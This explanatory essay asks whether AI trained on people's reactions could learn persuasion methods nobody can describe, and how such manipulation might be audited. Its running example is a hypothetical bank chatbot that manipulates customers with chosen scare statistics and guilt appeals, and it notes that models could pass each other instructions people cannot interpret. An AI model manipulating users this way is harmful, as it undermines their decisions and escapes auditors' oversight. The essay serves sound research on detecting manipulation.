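# Whether AI can learn to persuade in ways people cannot describe, and how manipulation is audited

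## Persuasion, manipulation and how their effects are measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe and do. A model trained on how people react to its messages might learn to do this in ways that no person could describe, teach or recognise. To find out whether this can happen, researchers first need definitions of persuasion and manipulation and a way to measure their effects.

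### Kinds of influence

A chatbot in a banking app might be used to move customers' savings into a five-year fixed-rate account that pays more interest than they get now but has a penalty for early withdrawal. Nearly anything the chatbot writes to that end is persuasion, which is influence, mainly through language, that aims to change what someone believes or does without force. Rational persuasion gives reasons and evidence the person can weigh, as when the chatbot states both interest rates, calculates the difference over five years and mentions the penalty. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, as when the chatbot dwells on how a good parent would have put this money away long ago. Deception deliberately causes someone to hold a false belief, for instance that the customer can withdraw at any time for free.

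Coercion and nudging both border on manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as leaving someone only one rational course of action, as a bank would if it froze the customer's card until she moved the money. A nudge changes the setting in which someone chooses, as when the app ticks the five-year account by default. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels help people reflect, but they find it plausibly manipulative to put the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders of nudging answer that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contains the reply that passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into one another, but that this does not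 excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

Other writers define these terms differently. Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use it to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Both groups treat deception as a special case of manipulation. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill excludes plain lying from manipulation and concedes that the exclusion may look ad hoc.

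El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, call an output manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition suits software because it applies to outputs rather than speakers and does not depend on what the system intends. The researchers admit that manipulation is hard to separate from persuasion in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

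They also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way the persuasion works, and consists in damage to the person's autonomy or to the integrity of her thinking. Outcome harm comes from what she then believes or does. The two can occur apart. An accurate, balanced pitch might lead the bank's customer to lock up her savings a month before she loses her job, which is outcome harm with no process harm. A guilt trip might push her into an account that serves her well, and the process harm remains. Rational persuasion escapes process harm only if the audience can follow it, though. For El-Sayed and colleagues, sound arguments in jargon the listener cannot understand are manipulation in disguise. (Legal definitions, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, turn mainly on outcomes.)

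### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers have offered several competing accounts of what it means for manipulation to bypass or weaken reason. Suppose the bank's chatbot has a few hundred true statistics about retirement to choose from. It tells a 58-year-old customer how many people with savings like hers run out of money before they die, because earlier customers who saw that figure became frightened and opened the account. The figure is correct and relevant to her decision, so whether the chatbot has manipulated her depends on which account of manipulation is right.

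If "bypassing reason" means that an influence never enters deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work, then the frightening figure does not bypass her reason, since she reads it and thinks about it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that on that reading, guilt trips and peer pressure would not be manipulation either. A looser reading, on which any non-rational influence counts, includes the frightening figure, but it also includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Widening "reason" to include fitting emotions would require explaining which fears are fitting, which is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

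Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly steering a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. The retirement figure is a borderline case. The person who receives it can see the number and probably notices her fear, but she cannot see why she was shown this number out of several hundred. If the selection is part of the influence, she has been manipulated, and adding "we show this because it scares people into saving" below the message would stop it from being manipulation.

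Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks the hidden-influence view of manipulation fails because people can be manipulated by influence they are aware of. In one of his examples, a woman who works in online marketing turns thirty and starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. His deeper objection is that the view makes the existence of manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has done the same thing whether or not the buyer notices, and a policy based on the view would shift towards educating the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by treating the attempt to hide influence as central and saying that the manipulator *succeeds* only if the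 target is unaware. This narrows the dispute but doesn't account for the marketer's case, because nobody was trying to hide anything from her.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, defines manipulation as the attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state, which may be a belief, a desire or an emotion, whether or not the influence is hidden. Whether the retirement figure is manipulative then depends on whether the fear fits the facts. In an example of Noggle's that Barnhill quotes, someone describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight, and Noggle denies that this is manipulation. The chatbot is not manipulating the customer if her risk is real and her fright is roughly in proportion. It is manipulating her if the figure leaves her terrified of a remote danger, or so absorbed in it that she never considers the withdrawal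 penalty.

Noggle's early account judges influence by the influencer's own standards, so I manipulate you if I try to make you more afraid than I think you should be. Noggle describes a related test by the political theorist Keith Dowding, which a speaker fails by making listeners fear what the speaker does not. Both tests are hard to apply to a language model, because it is far from clear that a model fears anything or holds a view about how frightened a listener ought to be. Noggle notices a similar problem with campaign advertisements, which may have dozens of authors who disagree about how good the reasons in them are. The natural fix is an objective standard, under which fear is faulty if it is out of proportion to the danger, whatever anyone involved thinks. Nagging and peer pressure pose a separate problem, since the person who gives in may have no false belief or misplaced emotion.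 In later work Noggle counts giving in against one's own better judgement as another kind of mistake, and so treats manipulation as inducing mistakes in general.

On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Sending the retirement figure counts as manipulative by this test, because the software sent it because it worked, and would have sent a worthless figure that worked better. The figure gave her a reason only by luck. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames this carelessness "indifference" and replaces the persuader's intention with a function, so that a recommender system built to hold attention can qualify although nobody intended any particular effect on any particular viewer. He accepts the odd-looking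 result that a politician who gives excellent arguments purely because they win votes is manipulating the voters. He also grants that the account may count too much of what generative AI produces as manipulation. He does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, since parents manipulate small children, often permissibly.

Of these accounts, only hidden influence and the strictest reading of bypassing reason require the target to be unaware of the influence. Some philosophers offer a variant in which the influence may be open but the intention behind it must be concealed. Even when an influence is hidden from its target, its designer may be able to explain it, as the designer of the retirement message could in one sentence.

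An investigator also needs different evidence under each account. Under Klenk's, she has to know how the system came to select the message, because the text alone shows very little about whether it was manipulative. Under Noggle's, she has to compare the customer's state of mind with the facts of the customer's situation. Under the hidden-influence view, she needs evidence of what the customer noticed or could have noticed.

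### Measuring a persuasive effect

Experiments mostly set these disputes aside and measure whether people changed. The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude or behaviour between people who encountered the persuader and a control group that did not.

Suppose 1,000 bank customers rate, from 0 to 100, how good an idea it would be to move their savings into the five-year account. A computer then randomly assigns each customer to talk for ten minutes with either the savings chatbot or a chatbot that discusses cooking. Afterwards, they all rate the idea again.

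| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings chatbot (500 people) | 42 | 53 | +11 |
| Cooking chatbot (500 people) | 42 | 45 | +3 |

The effect is 11 − 3 = 8 points. The control group is needed because people's answers also change for other reasons, such as thinking the question over, reading the news or guessing what the experimenter hopes to hear. Without random assignment, the customers who chose to discuss savings might already have been readier to change their minds. Chance also affects the estimate. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or about 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5.5 to 10.5 points.

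Effects on behaviour are calculated the same way. If 60 of the 500 people in the savings group (12%) open the account and 35 of the 500 in the control group (7%) do, the effect is 5 percentage points. Researchers often call points on the attitude scale percentage points too, although the term strictly applies only to shares of people. An average also doesn't show how the change was spread across people. An average effect of eight points might mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in five moved by forty points and the rest did not move.

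The measured effect of a persuasive conversation depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief on a 0–100 scale, then either talked with a model for at least five exchanges or read information cards. They then gave their final view and faced tasks that tested whether they would act on it, one of which involved money. The cards were one-sided, so a difference between the groups shows what the conversation added to slanted reading. The difference would probably have been larger against a control group that read nothing on the subject.

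Akbulut and colleagues use this measure, which they call efficacy, as a stand-in for outcome harm. For process harm, they count how often the model uses manipulative cues, meaning tactics on a prepared list, and call that frequency its propensity. They specify *persuasive* efficacy because a participant may have been swayed by good arguments, manipulative ones or both. The 8 points in the savings example have the same limit, since they could have come from the chatbot explaining compound interest well, frightening people, or doing something nobody has a name for.

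### Training a model on human reactions

A measure of persuasion can also be used as a training target, usually in a few ordinary steps.

Developers first show people messages from a model and record their reactions, which may be a rating, a click, a purchase or a change on the 0–100 scale. Often they show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better.

They then train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will respond to an output. It is typically a language model altered to return a single score. For paired comparisons, a standard formula turns scores into predictions. The probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward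 model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. It can then score messages that no human has read, at very little cost.

The simplest use of those scores is best-of-several selection. The chatbot drafts, say, sixteen replies to the customer, the reward model scores them all, and the app sends only the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of sixteen drafts scores on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the typical draft, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so the gain from each extra draft shrinks quickly.

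In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the model produces on its first attempt replies that it would once have written rarely or never. If the score comes only at the end of a long conversation, training favours early messages whose benefit can appear ten messages later. A reward model is reliable only near the examples it learned from, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the new model drifts from the original. Without this penalty, training tends to produce strange text that scores well but does not persuade real people.

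What the model learns depends on which reaction the developers recorded. Most commercial assistants learn partly from which replies people liked better. A system trained on attitude changes or purchases would learn to produce those instead. In each case the score measures the reaction and not how the message produced it, so a fair comparison of interest rates and a well-chosen scare earn the same reward if they affect the customer equally. This is the indifference Klenk describes, and it holds unless the developers add a test of the message itself to the score.

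## What it means for a method of persuasion to be beyond human description

If a bank trained its savings chatbot on customers' reactions until it sold more accounts than any human adviser, many people would call it a superhuman persuader. They could mean any of five things:

- The chatbot uses known methods better or faster than people can.
- It uses a method that nobody had named, but that people can name after studying it.
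- Analysts can name the method, but its target does not notice it.
- People can describe the method but cannot carry it out.
- People can find no description that lets them predict, recognise or reproduce the effect.

A method is indescribable only if the last claim holds. Several of the claims can be true of the same chatbot, which might recite familiar arguments very quickly and also time them in a way nobody has named. None of the claims shows how large the effect is. An indescribable method might move people far less than a trick from an old sales manual.

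A method can be hidden from its target and still be easy to describe, as with the bank's choice of a frightening retirement figure. Conversely, a customer might feel pushed, and complain about it, even though neither she nor anyone else could work out what in the conversation was pushing her.

### Testing a description

Nobody can examine every possible description of a method, so researchers test what people can do with the best one they have. The description must work for new messages and new people. Otherwise a transcript would count as a description, since the bank could resend its best-selling message word for word without knowing why it worked or how to write another.

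Suppose analysts think the chatbot's method is to mention a possible loss just after the customer has agreed with something. They can test this description by asking judges to read pairs of messages and guess which one persuaded customers more. Random guessing is right half the time, but judges using only common sense might be right 60% of the time, so the fair comparison is between judges who saw the description and judges who didn't. If those who saw it are right 75% of the time, the description captures part of what works.

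In a recognition test, judges try to tell which messages use the method and which don't. For example, they might separate messages the chatbot wrote after training from those it wrote before. People can pass this test and still be unable to predict which messages will persuade, just as an editor may recognize a columnist's style without knowing which columns readers will like.

In a reproduction test, a person or another model follows written instructions describing a chatbot's method to produce new messages, and experimenters measure the effect of those messages. If the original chatbot moves people by 8 points and the imitation moves them by 6, following the instructions reproduces 75% of the effect. If a model can follow the instructions but a person cannot, people can describe the method but not carry it out.

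In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's description of a behaviour could reproduce it, though they did not test persuasion. They gave Gemma, a small Google model, an invented word and trained only the numbers that represent that word, until using it in a request produced a chosen behaviour, such as replying in one sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with that description, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. On average across seven behaviours, the descriptions recovered 83% of the change, compared with 92% for the invented words themselves.

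The worst result came from one of the simplest behaviours, overusing the word "like". It made up 9% of all words in the training examples, compared with 0.3% in the model's normal answers, and most people who read a few of the examples could say what was odd. But the model's own description recovered only 32% of the increase in "like". A failed test is evidence against only the description tested, and a better one may be easy to find.

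Hewitt and colleagues also found an instruction that works even though it makes no sense to people. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of its invented word for one-sentence answers, it gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. One persuasive model could in principle pass an instruction like this to another, and the effect would carry over without people understanding the instruction. So when a model can reproduce an effect from written instructions, those instructions give people a description only if someone reading them can tell what they will do.

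### The unexplained remainder

For an explanation test, analysts measure the named features of each conversation and estimate how much each feature contributes to the persuasive effect. This splits the effect into two parts:

total effect = part explained by named features + unexplained remainder

Suppose the savings chatbot moves people by 8 points. Its conversations average 20 factual claims about savings and two appeals to guilt, while the control conversations about cooking contain neither. If analysts estimate that each claim adds 0.2 points and each guilt appeal adds 1 point, the named features account for 20 × 0.2 + 2 × 1 = 6 points, leaving a remainder of 2 points.

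Those 2 points might be due to chance rather than to a method nobody can describe. The confidence interval for the 8-point effect ran from about 5.5 to 10.5 points, so the remainder could easily be zero, even if the analysts knew the explained part exactly.

Poor measurement could produce the same gap. Software that counts guilt appeals will miss some and count some harmless sentences as appeals. If half the variation in its counts is error, a standard regression will estimate the effect of each appeal at about half its true size. An appeal that adds 2 points would seem to add 1, and the missing point per appeal would be included in the unexplained remainder.

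Counting factual claims also ignores how much more persuasive some are than others. Saying that the government insures an account may persuade far more people than saying what year the bank was founded, yet each counts as one claim. A chatbot that picks the better fact is more persuasive for a reason that the number of claims doesn't capture, although any human adviser could explain why the fact worked.

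A remainder near zero doesn't rule out an indescribable method either. If an unnamed method tends to appear in the same conversations as a named feature, the regression attributes the method's effect to that feature. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between AI and human persuaders nearly vanished once they accounted for the number of fact-checkable claims, but that number could stand in for something unnamed that varies with it. A remainder deserves more attention if it recurs in new samples and doesn't shrink as measurement improves. Even then, it makes sense to look for the missing feature before concluding that nobody can describe it.

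### A fast talker and a natural salesperson

An AI might win arguments about pensions by reciting three hundred relevant facts in ten minutes. The instruction "State as many relevant facts as you can" describes this method well enough for people to recognise it and predict when it will work. Another model could follow the instruction, but a person could not, because the method allows two seconds per fact. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made only about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, but championship debaters who studied its method still could not match it.

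The case is harder if the three hundred facts come from a stock of fifty thousand and the speaker somehow picks the ones that will persuade this listener. An experimenter could replace them with other true and relevant facts chosen at random. If the effect falls, the selection matters, and a description of the method would have to include the rule for choosing the facts.

A car dealer's best salesperson may not know why she outsells her colleagues. That is weak evidence that her method can't be described, because someone else may be able to explain it. A colleague who listens to recordings might notice that she goes quiet for several seconds after naming a price, teach trainees to do the same, and see their sales rise. The colleague would then have a description of her method. But if trainees improve only by sitting beside her for a year, and no manual helps, then people can learn the method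 without having a description of it. Even a confident explanation from her would need testing, because successful people are often wrong about why they succeed. A chatbot's account of its own methods needs testing too.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a play that Go tradition strongly discouraged at that stage. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo's network had estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. AlphaGo won the game and the match.

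Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the general concept behind AlphaGo's move 37 "is yet to be understood". Go players can at least describe the move as a shoulder hit, a familiar way of pressing on an opponent's stone diagonally from above, played one line higher than usual. In the online discussion *What was so great about move 37*, one commenter dismisses all such accounts as after-the-fact stories that the next program will overturn. It could help settle this to test whether players who learn an explanation get better at predicting when AlphaGo will play a high shoulder hit in positions they have not seen.

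People have put other AlphaGo inventions to use. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Hui, 2017) describes an early corner invasion that textbooks had long discouraged because the standard sequence lets the opponent build too much strength outside. AlphaGo left out some of the standard exchanges, so it gained territory while giving up less. Within about a year of the Lee Sedol match, at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean player, had won a tournament game with a different AlphaGo novelty. Nobody had named these methods before AlphaGo used them, but people could explain them afterwards.

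The effect on human play seems to have been broad. Scientific American describes research that found the quality of human Go players' decisions had stayed level for 66 years and began to climb after 2016–17. Their novel moves used to be worse on average than familiar ones, and became better. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from descriptions, because players can also copy a program's moves and practise against it. Human players still have not caught up with the programs. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start, as Lantz recounts in *Go lives*. The remaining gap could come from concepts nobody has described, or only from programs calculating faster than people can.

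### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it still arrived at many ideas that people already had names for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people did not have in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

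For each chess position, AlphaZero's network calculates a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction, v, in the space of those numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a v that relied on few of the numbers and satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's list of numbers in the chosen line and z⁻ the list in the worse one. The better line thus contains at least as much of the concept throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

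This produced many directions, some of which captured familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of those still left, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

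Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied the same puzzles with the lines of play AlphaZero chose, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or written explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
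| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues regard the study as a proof of concept, since four people is a very small sample and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have learned from the lesson to look for strange moves in general. The researchers doubt that players this strong needed a hint to do that, but a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have been a better check.

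If the improvement is real, the grandmasters learned something that nobody had managed to describe. When the researchers tried to explain one of the concepts, they described tactics that use the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends. That description fits many good chess plans and would hardly help anyone predict the next move. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. People might learn a persuasive method the same way, by reading a few hundred of a chatbot's most effective messages until they could recognize another effective one without being able to say how.

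The study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding, because the filters deliberately favoured concepts that another network could learn. Many of the concepts they removed were probably familiar or useless, so the removed concepts can't be treated as a collection of chess knowledge that people lack.

### Whose description, how long, and with what tools

Whether a method counts as indescribable depends partly on who reads the description. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century. They would lack the physics to see that it could cool a house, but could follow the explanation after some lessons on pressure and temperature. A persuasive method might likewise depend on an undiscovered regularity in human psychology. Analysts could read every message and see no reason for the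 method to work until a psychologist found the regularity. An audit only needs a description that trained specialists can use, even if most customers would not understand it.

Whether a method counts as indescribable also depends on how long a description is allowed to be. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. A chatbot's complete program and weights describe its behaviour perfectly, but nobody understands the chatbot by reading them. Without some limit on length, nothing would be indescribable, but a limit of one sentence would be too strict because most human skills would then count as indescribable. A reasonable limit is what a trained person can learn and apply.

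Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words for what machines have learned, as people did with "doomscrolling". They point out that a label alone explains nothing. But a method would no longer be indescribable if analysts learned a new word for it from examples, agreed on which messages the word covered, and could tell which of those messages would persuade people.

Better tools may also find descriptions that people missed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human chess concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that this method misses.

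Tools can also detect methods that no one can describe. A classifier trained on the bank's messages from before and after its chatbot learned from customers might tell the two sets apart 95% of the time, without anyone knowing which features it used. The bank could then block the later messages, still without a description of the chatbot's method.

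## The argument that training on human reactions could find such methods

A bank that keeps rewarding its savings chatbot for changing customers' minds might end up with a persuasive method that nobody at the bank can describe. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. What moves people depends partly on features of messages that people cannot report or predict.
2. Those features work consistently enough, across people and topics, for a system to learn them.
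3. A system can get enough feedback to learn them.
4. Using them would add a sizeable effect beyond what known methods achieve.
5. Some of them would resist description even after people had studied them.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about 17%. They are not independent, because if nobody can predict what persuades people, one possible reason is that there is little regularity to learn.

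### What people can report and predict

In a survey in the 1970s, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who describe the survey in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for reasons, they name whatever seems a plausible cause.

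This would explain why people also say they were influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Of the students whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description had added to the emotional impact. Students who read a version without it reported almost exactly the same impact.

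In a 1973 persuasion experiment covered by the review, the psychologists Goethals and Reckman put high school students into groups of three who agreed with one another about busing children to integrate schools. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. The experimenters then asked these students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against an earlier questionnaire. On average, the students remembered having opposed busing from the start. None of the students in the experiment said that the discussion had changed their position. Likewise, a customer may not know that a chatbot has changed their mind, let alone how it did so.

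Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics about introspection have confused mental processes with their causes. A shopper might know that she compared how the stockings felt and still not know why the last pair felt better. This distinction defends introspection but does little to weaken the argument about AI, which requires only that people miss the causes of their reactions.

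The results in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices described that person's weights less accurately than the person did, so participants were probably not just working out their weights from their own behaviour.

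But these participants were shown the nine attributes, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think about position. People may be good at saying how much a feature mattered once they know to consider it. A persuasive feature that nobody has thought of would be more like the position of the stockings than the size of a kitchen.

Predicting what will persuade other people seems to be at least as hard. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 political messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners had no meaningful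 advantage. Experience and expertise on the issue did not help, even though 91% of the practitioners worked directly on messaging, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

This is good evidence that professional intuition is poor, but weaker evidence that hidden features make messages persuasive. If the messages were all about equally effective, nobody could rank them. The experiment also collected fewer than 400 answers per message, so each measured effect is noisy, which would lower even a perfect forecaster's score unless analysts corrected for it. Experts also do not always fail. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about face masks more accurately than laypeople, although all the groups overestimated the effects.

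### Whether the features are stable enough to learn

Researchers have spent decades looking for features that reliably make a message more persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The typical correlation between the choice and the outcome was about 0.10, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the two versions. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 20, that is about 4 points. Both versions might still persuade people very well, because this figure measures only the difference between them.

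The effects were also inconsistent. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next similar study's result should fall. Stories were more persuasive than other formats on average, with a correlation of 0.07, but the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.24, so the next study could easily find that a story did worse. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values. The exceptions were giving more evidence and a sales trick called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the seller says something confusing, such as quoting a price in pennies, and immediately adds a reason to buy.

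Political advertising shows a similar pattern. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The effects varied about as much as they would by chance alone. An advertisement's effect depended little on who watched it, who paid for it, whether it attacked or promoted a candidate, or the week it was shown.

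A much larger collection did turn up real differences. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 video advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through a company called Swayable. They had every qualifying experiment the company ran, so the campaigns could not hide failures. After removing the variation due to chance, they estimated how much the true effects differed:

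| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last row suggests why Coppock and colleagues could not detect such differences in presidential advertisements with 34,000 people.

Luke Hewitt and colleagues then had students code the advertisements for 30 features that academics or campaign professionals consider important, including anger, new facts and how "pushy" the advertisement was. In 38 of 39 comparisons, a feature's association with persuasiveness changed in direction or statistical significance from one kind of election to another. Together, the main features explained between none and about a third of the variation, depending on the election and the outcome. The features that coders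 agreed on were just as inconsistent, so unreliable coding does not seem to be the reason.

These findings can support either side of the argument about AI. Some advertisements work better than others, and lists of features hardly explain why. That could be because features nobody has named account for much of the persuasion. Or each advertisement could have succeeded for reasons peculiar to one race in one month, in which case a system would learn little it could reuse. The missing reasons may also be ordinary ones that the coding was too coarse to capture, since coders put a damaging fact about a candidate and a dull one in the same category.

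In a doctoral thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Luke Hewitt (2022) had concluded from similar results that experiments can identify strong messages but theory cannot. This suggests that a system that learns from reactions could find such messages, though the results may not last long enough to use. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a message that had increased people's intention to follow public health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic had no detectable effect when the researchers tested it again about two weeks later. They could not tell whether the first result was due to chance or circumstances had changed.

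A tactic that works only in certain circumstances can still be learned if those circumstances follow a pattern. The bank's chatbot might learn that a joke helps with young customers on a Friday and hurts with everyone else. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for such rules by adding one or two conditions, such as the type of audience, and the results became no more consistent. But they could only use conditions that earlier researchers had recorded. A reward model could in effect combine hundreds of conditions, though it would need many reactions for each combination.

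### Getting enough feedback

Detecting small differences between messages takes a lot of people. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 6,300 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two messages. At $2.50 a person, the price that Luke Hewitt and colleagues obtained from practitioners, the test costs about $31,000. Detecting a half-point difference would cost four times as much. A reward model needs fewer reactions per message because it learns from every message at once, but it still depends on the same noisy reactions.

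Sceptics on AI safety forums have a central objection that language models learn about people mostly by reading, and that reading what people believe is poor practice for changing their minds. They argue that to train a model to persuade, a developer would have to hire huge numbers of people for it to practise on or find a cheap substitute.

Others reply that companies already have the data. Chatbot logs contain arguments that end with the user saying the chatbot was convincing, and online shops record every purchase. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), observe that AI systems already persuade people to buy products, watch videos and click on search results, and that systems may persuade without anyone designing them to. They also expect increasingly humanlike systems to form lasting relationships with users. Talking to the same customer every week for a year gives a chatbot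 data on how its earlier messages turned out.

The feedback that is easiest to collect often measures something other than persuasion. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that liking a message often goes with being persuaded by it, but that making a message more likable does not necessarily change people's attitudes. A purchase is better evidence of influence, although the customer might have bought the product anyway. Lasting changes of belief take time to measure. If the bank wants customers who still approve of the five-year account six months later, it has to wait six months for each result, then use that one result as feedback on every message in the conversation.

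Developers could avoid the wait with simulated users, which are language models that play the person being persuaded. They are cheap and answer at once, but the persuader can learn only those patterns in human reactions that the simulation reproduces. A model trained on what people write may reproduce their explanations of why they changed their minds, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers show how wrong such explanations can be. The persuader may also find messages that work only on the simulation.

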